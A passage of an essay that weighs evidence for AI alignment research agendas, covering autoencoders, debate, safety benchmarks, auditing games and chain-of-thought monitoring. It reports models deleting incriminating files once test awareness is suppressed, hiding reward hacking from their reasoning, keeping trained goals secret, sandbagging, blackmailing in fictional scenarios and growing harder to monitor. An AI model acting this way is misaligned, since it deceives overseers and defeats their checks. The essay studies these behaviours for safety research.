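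Some uses of autoencoders did hold up. They had helped researchers notice things they weren't looking for, such as a model's internal signal for whether it can recall facts about a person, or signs that it plans ahead. They had also helped auditors find a goal that other researchers had deliberately hidden in a model. In the harmful-request study, they revealed that the harmful and harmless examples differed in irrelevant formatting, which a probe could have relied on instead of harmfulness. The team still considered them a good tool for discovery, but thought that someone who already knows what to look for usually does better with a set of examples built for that purpose.

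The main attraction of an autoencoder was that it might reveal a dangerous concept nobody had thought to label, and the tests didn't measure that. They used a known concept, because a linear probe needs examples already labelled harmful or harmless. The probe was also close to perfect, so there was hardly any room to beat it. But Smith and colleagues would have counted a near-tie as encouraging, and the autoencoders fell well short of one. The tests were therefore good evidence against autoencoders as a general-purpose tool, but much weaker evidence about their value for finding unknown concepts.

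A broader objection, close to Richard Ngo's complaint about theories of change, is that judging research by present tasks will discard the rare fundamental discoveries that matter most. The team conceded that this might be true and that its members disagreed about how much undirected research to do. But it replied that researchers already do too much of this work because they enjoy it, so the next person to join the field should probably do something more practical. A long-standing critic of interpretability made the opposite complaint, that the disappointment was foreseeable and the field took years too long to notice.

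### Were the neurons readable all along?

The case for autoencoders rested on an earlier judgement that studying individual neurons was hopeless. In 2023, Anthropic's researchers rated neurons in a small language model on how well a person could explain them, and the median score was 0 out of 14. In an OpenAI project the same year, researchers could explain only about 1.7% of the neurons they examined, even by their most generous measure. Nick Cammarata, who started that project, had helped find some of the first examples of neurons that respond to several unrelated things.

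In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata, who now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued that the field, including himself, had misread this evidence. From preliminary checks of one open language model, he estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main job and about 7% have two related jobs, treating each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. Many apparently unrelated triggers turn out to be linked by how the neuron developed. For example, one neuron at first responded to the letters "iy", later to "diy" as well, and eventually to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports his explanation that the famous cat-and-car neuron responds to a V shape found in both.

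Cammarata also retrained the old image model with modern improvements to its design, keeping its size and training data the same. In the new version, 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original.

Several other studies support the same conclusion. Arora, Wu and colleagues had already found that neurons give as sparse a description of a language model as autoencoders do (*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, 2026). Tigges, Kowal and colleagues removed the weakest 92% of neuron activations in part of a model and raised its prediction error by only 2.9% (*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, 2026). They also found that a second model, given short written descriptions of neurons, could distinguish passages that make them fire from random text with 95% accuracy. At Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap studied what neurons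 add to a model's output as well as what activates them (*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, 2026). A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

These results seem to support the verdict against autoencoders, since a tool for untangling neurons is less valuable if most neurons were never badly tangled. But they undermine the earlier verdict against neurons. In 2023, researchers attributed their failure to explain neurons to the nature of networks, but much of it may have come from their tools and the older models they studied. Similarly, the search for Air France Flight 447 picked up no signal because the beacon had failed, not because the wreckage was elsewhere.

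These studies also raise the question of whether DeepMind's test shows that a method fails to provide understanding. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap used neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples, so they would probably have failed DeepMind's test too. If neurons are as readable as these studies suggest, losing to a trained classifier isn't good evidence that a method fails to provide understanding. However, losing to a classifier counts more heavily against autoencoders, because they take a lot of compute to train, while neurons need no extra training.

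It is too early to say that DeepMind was wrong to give up on complete explanations. Cammarata warns that his 90% depends on what counts as one job and how many weak activations to include. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 models needed for each token (a word or piece of a word) to keep the rise in error to 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 38% in the smallest model to 22% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. Even a person who understood every one of those neurons would still have to explain how they work together. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center thinks researchers understand less than 0.01% of what goes on inside the best models, and Chris Potts of Stanford called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. Some decent experiments now support that hunch, but they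 mostly concern single neurons.

### Debate fails one test and passes another

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way for a weak judge to supervise stronger AI systems by having them argue against each other. They hoped a lie would be harder to defend than to expose. In their first experiment, two programs took turns revealing pixels of a handwritten digit to a classifier, one arguing for the right digit and the other for a wrong one. With six pixels, the classifier was right 88.9% of the time, compared with 59.4% when the pixels were random. This showed that the game could work when the judge was a simple program, but gave little evidence about whether it would work with human judges.

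The first careful tests on people were discouraging. In 2022 Alicia Parrish and colleagues had people who knew a long text write arguments for a right and a wrong answer to a question about it. Judges who hadn't read the whole text were no more accurate with the arguments than without them. A second round, with counter-arguments, didn't help either. But short extracts from the text did improve accuracy in the first study, so the judges could use good evidence.

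Julian Michael and colleagues tried again in 2023 with the same kind of question. This time the debaters argued live over several rounds, quoted the text, and responded to the judge. Judges chose the right answer 84% of the time, compared with 74% when they questioned a single adviser who might be arguing for the wrong answer. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues used language models as debaters. Human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help, and weaker models acting as judges improved from 48% to 76%.

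An evaluator who closed the agenda after the 2022 studies would have done so just before a better design reversed the result. The later studies differed from the earlier ones in several ways, including the debaters' skill, so it isn't clear which change mattered most. Michael and colleagues also compared debate with a possibly dishonest adviser, which is an easier standard to beat than the judge's unaided answer.

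A more serious limitation of the positive results is that the debaters could see a text that the judge couldn't, so part of the benefit may have come from passing on quotations. Zachary Kenton and colleagues at DeepMind tested this in 2024 by adding tasks in mathematics, coding and logic, where the judge had the same information as the debaters but less ability. Debate still beat a single adviser assigned a random side. It also beat letting the judge answer alone when the judge lacked the text, but the results of that comparison were mixed on the other tasks. Those mixed results are probably more relevant to debate's original purpose of supervising systems that are smarter than their overseers.

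Accuracy scores also can't settle a theoretical problem that Beth Barnes and Christiano described in 2020, after experiments with human debaters. A dishonest debater can build a long argument containing an error that neither side can find, so the honest debater may know the conclusion is false but be unable to show the judge where the argument goes wrong. In 2025 Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras designed a new form of debate in which, under certain assumptions, an honest debater can win without much more computation than the opponent uses. This is progress on the step that seemed most likely to fail. Researchers would still have to show that arguments about real problems satisfy the assumptions and that training produces honest debaters.

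### Which silences were informative?

| Decision or result | What people had observed | Would a working agenda have done better? |
|---|---|---|
| Small grant for agent foundations, 2016 | Lukewarm reviews | Probably not, by MIRI's own advance prediction |
| MIRI drops its new directions, 2020 | Few concrete results after three years | Probably, if it was going to be ready in time |
| The field turns away from neurons, by 2023 | Researchers could explain very few | Perhaps not, with the tools and models of the time |
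| DeepMind gives autoencoders less priority, 2025 | Losses to simple probes | Yes as a general tool, less clearly for discovery |
| Debate gives people no benefit, 2022 | No gain in accuracy from written arguments | Not necessarily in that format |

DeepMind's negative results are the most informative of these. The team had said what a useful autoencoder should be able to do, compared it with a strong alternative, and could cite similar findings from other groups. MIRI's conclusion in 2020 is harder to assess because outsiders never saw the work. Its leaders had strong reasons to want the project to succeed, so their decision to stop is fairly good evidence that it was going badly, but it doesn't show which of Soares's three explanations was right.

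The tests of neurons and the early debate studies were poorer indicators, and the mistake about neurons lasted much longer. Researchers tried a new form of debate within about a year, but most of the field moved on from neurons to autoencoders, so for several years few people had a reason to repeat the old test with better tools. An evaluator who turns down an agenda because of a failed test could keep the test and rerun it when the tools improve, which would usually take far less work than continuing the whole agenda.

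## What do benchmark scores and falling misbehaviour rates show?

AI companies mostly report how their finished models behave, such as how many harmful requests a model refuses or how often it cheats or sabotages its task in a test. Improvements in these figures can be hard to interpret, as with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025.

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* describes 100 invented scenarios that tempt a model to do something unethical. In one, the model has been leaking its employer's techniques to students. A compliance scan is coming, and the model could delete the incriminating files during a maintenance window when nothing would log the deletion. The previous model, Sonnet 4, took a misaligned action in about 11% of the scenarios. Sonnet 4.5 did so in none of them, but in more than 80% it wrote that it seemed to be in a test.

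Anthropic's researchers wanted to know what the model would do if it didn't suspect a test. They looked for directions in its activations that seemed to represent tests, fiction or fakery. Ten came from sparse autoencoders. The other four came from pairs of prompts. For example, the researchers took the activations for "The following is a fictional scenario" and subtracted those for the same sentence with "real" instead of "fictional". If $v$ is one of these directions and $h$ is the model's activation at some token, they replaced $h$ with

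$$h' = h - c\,v$$

at every token. They chose $c$ by trial and error, so that the change had a clear effect without making the model write nonsense.

Suppressing any of the 14 directions made the model mention tests less often. Suppressing some of them also made it misbehave, in at most 8–9% of scenarios and in 5% or fewer for most directions. In the compliance scenario, it did its routine work and then deleted the files. When the researchers suppressed ten random autoencoder features instead, the model took no misaligned actions, so the misbehaviour wasn't just a result of disturbing the network.

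The 8–9% is the worst result from 14 attempts. In 50 other scenarios, about sabotaging research, suppression raised Sonnet 4.5's rate from zero to a few per cent, while Sonnet 4's ordinary rate was over 40%. In a set about financial crimes, Sonnet 4.5's rate stayed at zero under suppression. Recognising tests might therefore explain most of the improvement over Sonnet 4 in the set that gave 8–9%, but only a little of it in the sabotage scenarios. The real improvement may also be larger than these figures suggest, because Anthropic compared Sonnet 4.5 under suppression with Sonnet 4 under normal conditions. If Sonnet 4 also behaved better when it suspected a test, its true rate in the first set was higher than the 11% measured.

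With test awareness suppressed, a version of Sonnet 4.5 from partway through training misbehaved much more than the final version. Later training therefore seems to have improved the model in ways that don't depend on recognising tests. The blogger thezvi makes a similar case in *Claude Sonnet 4.5*, noting that the model's behaviour also improved in situations it could not have told apart from real use. But Fortune (2025) reports that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, could not rule out that test awareness partly explained the model's low rate of deception.

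Anthropic points out that none of this requires a scheming model. Noticing a test might remind the model of its ethical principles. That would weaken the evidence about as much as scheming would, because the model might not get the same reminder in real use.

Two models that both score 0% for misbehaviour may behave quite differently outside tests if one got there partly by learning what tests look like. Among the ways a surrogate can fail, this looks most like a marker that doesn't drive the disease, as when torcetrapib raised HDL cholesterol without preventing heart disease. For Sonnet 4.5, the misbehaviour rate seems to have failed only partly as a surrogate.

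Anthropic drew a stricter conclusion about its next small model, Claude Haiku 4.5. In the model's system card, which the software developer Simon Willison quotes, the company declined to publish full results from three families of extreme scenarios. The model had often recognised them as tests, so Anthropic did not trust its behaviour in them to show what it would do in a real emergency.

### What do most safety benchmarks measure?

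Few benchmark designers check their scores this carefully. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks, which they coded by hand, and they regard their exact counts as indicative.

| Feature | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Bases its definitions or measures on an established framework, regulation or standard | 38% |
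| Says which risks it leaves out | 34% |
| Tests only single exchanges | 68% |
| Relies mainly on pass/fail rates | 79% |
| Covers only known risks, defined in advance | 81% |
| Uses a fixed set of test items | 89% |

The reliance on single exchanges matters a great deal for alignment because the failures that most worry researchers involve agents working for hours with real tools. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, compare a model that reads a short description of a dilemma with an agent that faces it. A model answering a questionnaire might read that its developer will replace it tomorrow, then have to say whether it would secretly copy itself. An agent would have to work out the same fact from emails, chat messages and files, mostly about other things, and could take many actions that no questionnaire lists. Hellrigel-Holderbaum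 and Young admit that their evidence against applying questionnaire results to agents is preliminary.

Yu and colleagues make ten recommendations for benchmark designers. To cover more risks, designers should state their blind spots, use open-ended methods to search for new failures, and include known machine learning problems, such as data unlike the model's training data. To turn a score into an estimate of risk, they should account for how often each kind of request occurs, justify their severity scales, and report uncertainty with a safety margin. For measurement, they should define each harm and say whose values the definition reflects, record exact model and test versions, draw on real conversations, and keep revising the benchmark with the people affected.

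Allowing for how often requests occur can change the picture completely. Yu and colleagues multiply the share of requests that a model fails to refuse by how common such requests are in real use. Claude 3 Haiku, a model from 2024, refused 97.8% of self-harm requests in one benchmark and 84.8% of requests for sexual content, which look like fairly similar scores. But self-harm requests made up 0.05% of real conversations and sexual requests 5.93%, so the estimated rates of unrefused requests are

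$$0.022 \times 0.0005 \approx 0.00001 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.152 \times 0.0593 \approx 0.009.$$

The second is about 800 times the first. (The paper prints a lower figure for sexual content, which doesn't follow from its own inputs.) This ratio doesn't measure how bad each failure is, so severity needs a separate estimate.

These recommendations would mostly improve evidence about present harms. We have no data on how often a future system will have a good opportunity to seize power, or how often it would take one.

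### Does a safety score just track capability?

A safety score can also rise simply because models are becoming more capable overall. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) is named after the practice of presenting such gains as safety progress, and proposes a test for it.

The researchers collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning, then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of scores that varied most across the models. This combination captured about 71% of the variation, so they used it as a measure of general capability. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety score, and calculated the correlation between the capability ranking and each safety ranking.

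Two popular measures of alignment with human preferences were strongly correlated with capability. The correlation was 78.7% for MT-Bench, in which a language model grades conversations, and 62.1% for Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, and Ren and colleagues counted anything below 40% as low. Scores on MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena also rose with the computing power that developers used for training.

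A safety score that correlates strongly with capability can still be useful, since more capable models may cause fewer accidents. But researchers can't credit an alignment agenda for a rise in that score unless they compare models of equal capability with and without its method. A low correlation doesn't show that a score is good, because random numbers would also have a low correlation with capability.

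Later studies of other safety measures have mostly found weaker links to capability. *PropensityBench* (2025) reports a correlation of only about 0.10 between capability and a measure of whether agents avoid using dangerous capabilities. In *XL-SafetyBench* (2026), models resisted attacks better in languages where general ability was higher, with a correlation of −0.47 between ability and the attackers' success. The correlation shrank to −0.03 after the researchers removed the average for each model and each language, which suggests that models with unusually high ability in a particular language were not unusually resistant to attacks in it.

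*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han et al., 2026) found that the direction of the correlation can even reverse. Among about 20 models from 2024 and 2025, those with more knowledge were better at customer-service tasks (a correlation of 0.60) but more likely to blackmail someone or leak information in fictional scenarios (a correlation of −0.44 between knowledge and safety). With 40 models, the second correlation weakened to −0.16. An apparent trade-off between two safety benchmarks also disappeared with more models, from −0.64 with seven to 0.02 with 18. A quarter of random groups of seven would have shown a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative, so this test can easily mislead when used on only a handful of models.

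### Goodhart's law in a model and in a field

Under Goodhart's law, a measure tends to lose its link with the goal once people or systems optimise for the measure. *EvalSafetyGap* uses a standard division into four mechanisms. In the regressional kind, choosing the top scores means choosing some that were lucky, which is probably why bevacizumab's first trial looked so good. In the extremal kind, the link holds over the usual range but fails beyond it, as it might with models much more capable than today's. In the causal kind, the measure and the goal have a common cause, so raising the measure directly doesn't advance the goal. In the adversarial kind, someone or something exploits the measure for its own ends.

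*EvalSafetyGap* warns against diagnosing the mechanism from symptoms alone. If a model's misbehaviour rate is zero but rises when researchers suppress its awareness of being tested, the mechanism could be causal or adversarial, and the remedies differ. Repeating a test can correct for luck, but it won't help against a model that recognises the test every time.

Google's safety card for Gemini 4 Argon, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives an example from a small experimental training run in which the training process had access to the model's written reasoning and could reward it. Signs of reward hacking, where the model earns reward by exploiting flaws in the scoring, rose by 26% over the run. Yet words connected with hacking became 61% less common in the reasoning, and the share of hacks that the model never mentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Someone who counted only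 the words would have reported a large improvement while the behaviour got worse. In a similar run where the training process had no access to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed about the same.

The law can affect a whole field even if every researcher is honest and no model is scheming. Suppose researchers propose 100 alignment methods. Twenty make models safer, ten only make them better at recognising tests, and seventy do nothing. In each round of testing, the chance of lowering the measured misbehaviour rate is 50% for a method that makes models safer, 90% for one that teaches test recognition, and 5% for a useless one. Funders keep only the methods that lower the rate, and results in different rounds are independent.

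The first round of testing raises the share of surviving methods that make models safer from 20% to 44%, but that share falls to 38% after the second round and 26% after the third. The first round removes most of the useless methods, and later rounds mainly select for methods that are best at passing the test. Researchers who see which projects get funded will also propose more like them, which would make the decline faster.

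A benchmark can fail in a less harmful way by becoming saturated, which means the best models all get similar scores. *EvalSafetyGap* cites a study of 60 widely used benchmarks that found high or very high saturation in 29. When a field keeps choosing between methods by tiny differences on a saturated benchmark, its choices are mostly due to chance.

### Reading what a model writes while it works

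Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. This reasoning can reveal things that behaviour alone doesn't. For example, Sonnet 4.5 remarked on being in a test, and the OpenAI agent wrote that its exploit was out of scope before carrying on with it. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) recommended in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that developers monitor this reasoning, but warned that monitoring misses some misbehaviour and might not remain useful.

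In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported an encouraging result, that leading models were poor at controlling what they wrote while reasoning. By December the outlook was worse. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that some are weakening faster than the institute expected.

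Newer models can generally solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning, and are better at leaving things out of it when researchers tell them to. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news summary of the findings, points out that the second result comes from tests with explicit instructions, so it doesn't show how often models leave things out in ordinary use. The institute still considers monitoring useful, especially against misbehaviour that is hard to hide or takes a lot of reasoning.

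OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) helps to explain the trend. Models that predict text better after the first stage of training can do more reasoning without writing it down, and some later training can give them more control over what they write. The researchers call these two abilities imperfect measures of how easy a model is to monitor, but expect visible reasoning to become less informative as models improve. A forum post by draganover (2026), *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects more evidence for the link with text prediction and urges all leading companies to publish their own figures. If the link holds, this indicator will weaken as models get better at predicting text, even if nobody trains against it.

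The rate of detected misbehaviour can fall while the true rate stays the same. For example, a monitor might find signs of misbehaviour in a model's reasoning on 4% of tasks one year and 2% the next. If 80% of misbehaviour showed up in the reasoning in the first year and only 40% in the second, the true rate was 5% in both years. A company that reports how often its monitor finds misbehaviour should therefore also try to estimate what share of misbehaviour shows up in the reasoning. It may sometimes not realise that it needs to. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro had unusually strong control over its reasoning, which nobody noticed at its release because the test for it didn't exist yet.

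The decline might be partly reversible. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) added a stage of training that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's own output, without using a monitor as the judge. Monitoring improved in all three models whose reasoning had become less informative. The result is promising, but these models had been deliberately altered, and it is not yet known whether it carries over to the strongest models.

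### The case for measuring behaviour anyway

Behavioural tests are practical for a developer to run on every new version of a model, and they catch real faults. In the blackmail and leaking scenarios that Wang and colleagues used, Mistral-Large misbehaved in 85% of its decisions and o3-mini in 1%. Small changes to the scenarios are unlikely to explain a gap that wide. A developer whose model misbehaved as often as Mistral-Large would have good reason to fix it before giving it access to anyone's email.

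A bad score can also be informative when a good one isn't. Suppose a dangerous model has a 30% chance of failing a test and a safe one has a 2% chance. A failure multiplies the odds that the model is dangerous by 15, while a pass multiplies them by only $0.7/0.98$, or about 0.71. If the dangerous model recognises most tests and fails only 5% of the time, a failure still multiplies the odds by 2.5, but a pass barely changes them. For similar reasons, if an alignment method can't make today's models pass, that is evidence against it, unless its supporters said in advance that it would work only on more capable ones.

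Even a bad score needs some checking, though. R-Judge is a benchmark that gives models records of an agent's actions and asks whether they are unsafe. Its main score, $F_1$, combines the share of "unsafe" verdicts that are right with the share of unsafe records that the model catches. About 52.7% of the records are unsafe, so a program that always answers "unsafe" gets

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.527 \times 1}{0.527 + 1} \approx 0.69.$$

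Wang and colleagues found that five of 21 real models scored lower than this, although all five had some ability to tell safe records from unsafe ones. The model best at recognising harmless records scored just 0.70. Someone who read only the main score could reject a useful monitor in favour of one that flags everything.

### When is a score evidence about future systems?

A good score is evidence about more capable systems only if whatever produced it persists as models improve. Llama-3.1-8B, a small and fairly weak model, scored safest of 18 models on AgentHarm, which gives agents harmful tasks and measures how much of each they complete. But AgentHarm counts a failed attempt as safe, so the model may have scored well partly because it couldn't do the harm. That kind of safety disappears as capability grows.

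In *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 both got perfect scores because a filter blocked every harmful prompt before it reached the model. The result is reassuring about misuse of those services, but it is no evidence of how either model would have responded to the prompts, or of what a future model would do if the danger came from its own plans instead of a user's request.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young identify two assumptions behind any broad safety score from a questionnaire: that the model's answers predict its behaviour as an agent with tools, and that this behaviour predicts how it will act in the relevant real situations. Researchers can test both assumptions on current models by putting the same model in realistic agent tasks, suppressing its awareness that it is being tested, as Anthropic did, and using measures that nobody trained or selected it on. If the score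 stays about the same across these tests, it deserves considerable trust as a description of that model.

A claim about future systems also assumes that the method's effect will persist as capability increases. The closest equivalent to medicine's trial-level analysis would treat each model release as a trial. A company could record how much each change in training lowered the misbehaviour rate in tests, and how much it lowered the rate that monitoring and investigation found in real use. If the two reductions had moved together over ten releases, including some with large jumps in capability, the test would have a track record as a surrogate for behaviour in real use. The record would still have gaps, because the test and the monitoring would also agree when both missed the same failure.

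Researchers can also check how a method's effect changes with model size. Suppose a method cuts misbehaviour by 60% in a small model, 40% in a medium one and 20% in a large one, each compared with the same model without the method. Each result would look like a success on its own, but together they suggest that the method will stop working in models not much larger than these. A steady 40% reduction across all three sizes would be much better evidence for the agenda, even though the reduction in the small model would be smaller.

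## Are blind tests, advance predictions and proofs better indicators?

A falling misbehaviour rate shows only that particular models misbehave less in particular tests. Supporters of an agenda usually also want to understand how models go wrong, or to have a method that will still work on later models. One way to test supporters is to hide a fault in a model and see whether they can find it.

In an auditing game, a red team trains a model to have a secret fault, and a blue team looks for it without knowing what it is. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known game in 2025. Their model's hidden goal was to do whatever would score highly with reward models, the programs that grade a language model's answers during training. The model could state this goal, but the researchers had trained it to keep it secret. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that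 three of the four blue teams found the goal.

Researchers can rerun a game with AI auditors as often as they like, whereas people can't replay it once they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes an agent that won the same game in 13% of attempts. It tended to fixate on its early guesses. When the researchers ran many copies and combined their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. Both rates may overstate the agent's ability, because Anthropic developed it on the same game it used to test it. Another agent, which searched for problems without knowing what kind to expect, found seven of ten planted behaviours.

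AuditBench is a larger test, with 56 models that each have one of 14 hidden faults, such as a preference for Russia's interests or a habit of cheating on impossible coding tasks. An AI investigator that could only chat with the models identified the fault in 35.5% of runs. With the best additional tool, which made each model continue many pieces of raw text, it succeeded in 58.0%.

AuditBench also provides evidence on whether sparse autoencoders can reveal problems that nobody thought to look for, a question that Google DeepMind's tests left open. The autoencoders raised an AI investigator's success at finding one fault, a bias against AI regulation, from one run in 16 to eight in 16, although several other tools did better. They helped very little over the whole benchmark, but part of the problem was how the investigator used them. In a model that cheated on coding tasks, the autoencoder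 picked out concepts related to competitive programming, yet the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles. A tool's failure when an AI agent uses it is therefore fairly weak evidence against the tool.

### What do a few wins or losses show?

*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested a lighter version of the audit Anthropic runs before it releases a model. A human auditor with an automated agent had two hours to judge five models, three of which sometimes sabotaged Anthropic's work. The auditor classified all five correctly. The agent's own summaries and scores exposed only one saboteur, because clear evidence in individual transcripts got lost among thousands of other transcripts.

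These sabotaging models did not try to hide, and there were only three. An audit that catches 37% of such models would still catch all three about one time in 20.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder problem. Sandbagging is when a model hides its abilities during a test. The red team, at the UK AI Security Institute, made two models that sandbagged and three that didn't but had distracting quirks. After 160 person-hours, the blue team had classified only one of the five correctly. It had flagged all three that didn't sandbag and missed one that did. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, it got two right, slightly worse than the average result from tossing a coin.

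Including models without faults matters because otherwise an auditor can do well by always reporting a fault. AuditBench has a milder version of this problem. All its models have a fault, and the investigator can submit ten guesses, only one of which has to be right. A tool could raise the success rate just by suggesting a wider range of common faults.

How reassuring a clean audit is depends on how often the audit finds the kind of fault in question. Suppose an evaluator thinks a model has a 10% chance of a serious hidden fault, and the audit never raises false alarms. If the audit would find such a fault 58% of the time, a clean result lowers the chance of a fault to about 4.5%. On the hardest type of model in AuditBench, the average success rate was 22%, and at that rate a clean result lowers the chance of a fault only to 8%. An evaluator needs to know which of these rates applies to the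 faults that arise in real models.

### Do planted faults resemble natural ones?

Researchers usually plant a fault by training a finished model on a narrow set of examples. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 such models. The researchers compared each model's activations on unrelated text with the original model's. The difference often revealed the subject of the extra training, and an agent given this information was far better at identifying that subject than one that could only chat with the model. Natural faults probably leave fainter traces, so tools that succeed on planted faults may do worse on natural ones. The researchers recommended mixing as much unrelated data as possible into the extra training.

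That remedy isn't reliable. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) planted three harmless quirks, including false beliefs about baking cakes, in 61 small models. They used seven training methods, adjusted so that versions of the same quirk were about equally strong. In eight comparisons with one interpretability tool, mixing in unrelated data made the quirk harder to find in two, made it easier in two and made little difference in four. Passing the quirk to a different model, by training that model on the first one's answers, had a larger effect, lowering the tool's average success from 41.1% to 16.3%.

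Planting a fault can also make it harder to find. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) used a gentler method to retrain 80 models that other researchers had given a secret decision rule. The original versions had lost some general ability, and their written reasoning looked unnatural. A common tool that translates a model's intermediate activations into words improved most on the models that recovered most of their ability. So a clumsily planted fault might make an interpretability method look better or worse than it is.

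In *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science*, Marks warns that researchers could end up with techniques that work only on faults planted for testing. Marks suggests also testing auditors on released models whose faults arose naturally and were found later, such as the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew for flattering its users. Researchers could then check the auditors' findings against the known faults. The test would not cover faults that nobody has found, and an AI auditor's training data might include descriptions of the known ones.

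A little evidence of this kind already exists. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. It noted some mild misbehaviour that Anthropic's alignment assessment had missed, and suspected there might be more. One possible reason is that audits are often easy for models to recognise. *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) measured how well automated audits could pass for real use. Giving the auditor real system instructions, tools and code raised the score from 4.6% to 32.8%.

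### Measures that nobody trained on

Auditing games test whether researchers can find a fault. An evaluator can test whether a training method has removed a fault by using measures that were not used in the training. *Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) turns this idea into a formal definition of alignment.

They describe what people want from a system as a large collection of requirements. Each requirement $t$ has a loss, which measures how badly the system does, a distribution of situations in which to test it, and a highest acceptable average loss $\tau_t$. For a self-driving car, one requirement might concern how closely it matches human driving on ordinary roads, and another how often it crashes when something unexpected appears. If $\mathcal{T}$ is the whole population of requirements and $r_t(h)$ is the average loss of a model $h$ on requirement $t$, the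 aim is to find a model with a low chance of violating a requirement drawn at random:

$$\Pr_{t\sim\mathcal{T}}\big(r_t(h) > \tau_t\big).$$

The car can't make up for crashes by driving more smoothly, because once it meets a requirement it gets no credit for doing better.

Developers train on a sample of requirements and hold others back. The "mis-alignment gap" is

$$G(h) = R(h;\mathcal{T}) - R(h;\mathcal{T}_{tr}),$$

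where $\mathcal{T}_{tr}$ is the set used in training and $R$ is the average squared amount by which the model exceeds the acceptable loss. Suppose a model meets every training requirement but exceeds the limit by 0.5 on a fifth of all requirements. The gap is then $0.2 \times 0.5^2 = 0.05$. A small gap is reassuring only if the model also does well on the training requirements, since it could do equally badly on both.

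The main practical result is a formula for how much testing is enough. Suppose losses run from 0 to 1, and an evaluator wants to rule out a model that violates more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of requirements by more than a margin $\gamma$. The evaluator can draw $2\ln(1/\delta)/\varepsilon$ requirements at random, test the model on $\ln 2/(2\gamma^2)$ examples of each, and accept it only if it passes them all. A model that bad would then be accepted with probability at most $\delta$. With $\varepsilon = \delta = 0.05$ and $\gamma = 0.1$, this takes 120 requirements and 35 examples of each. Ruling out violations of more than one requirement in a million raises the number of requirements to about six million, so the method offers little protection against very rare catastrophes.

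The guarantee holds only if the developers settled on the model before the evaluator drew the requirements. If a team submits 20 bad versions, each with a 5% chance of passing its own fresh test, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes. A field that keeps the methods with the best held-out scores gradually turns those scores into training targets, as happens with ordinary benchmarks.

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua offer theorems rather than experiments. They don't know in general when success on the training requirements will carry over to the rest, which is what an agenda's supporters most need to show. They also can't guarantee that the chosen population of requirements represents what people really want, since a thousand nearly identical requirements could leave out something important. A model that behaves well whenever it notices a test may pass the held-out tests for the same reason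 it passed the others.

An evaluator could choose the held-out measures to resemble the jump to more capable systems. For example, a researcher might train a model to be honest on questions that a ten-year-old could check, then measure its honesty on questions that only a specialist could. Success would be decent evidence that the method generalizes to harder questions, though the gap between specialists and superhuman systems may be much wider. If the method failed, its supporters would need a good reason to expect it to work across that larger gap.

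### Present problems with the same cause

Some researchers prefer to look for problems that arise naturally in today's models from the same process as a feared future one. They call these problems structural proxies. They start with a process, such as a model learning something slightly different from what its developers intended, and look for places where it already causes trouble, whereas researchers who plant a fault usually start with the bad behaviour and work out how to produce it.

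Adversarial attacks are one example. A tiny change to a photograph can make an image model misidentify it, and a string of odd text can make a chatbot answer a request it would normally refuse. In both cases the attacker exploits a difference between what the developers wanted the model to learn and what it learned. A very capable model with slightly wrong values would have the same kind of problem, with worse consequences. If someone found a way to train image models to classify even the most cleverly altered pictures as people do, that would be a reason for more optimism about values too. Researchers have worked on this for more than ten years without a full solution, which is some evidence that the underlying problem is hard.

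An evaluator shouldn't count a filter that blocks attacks as progress on the structural proxy, because it leaves what the model has learned unchanged.

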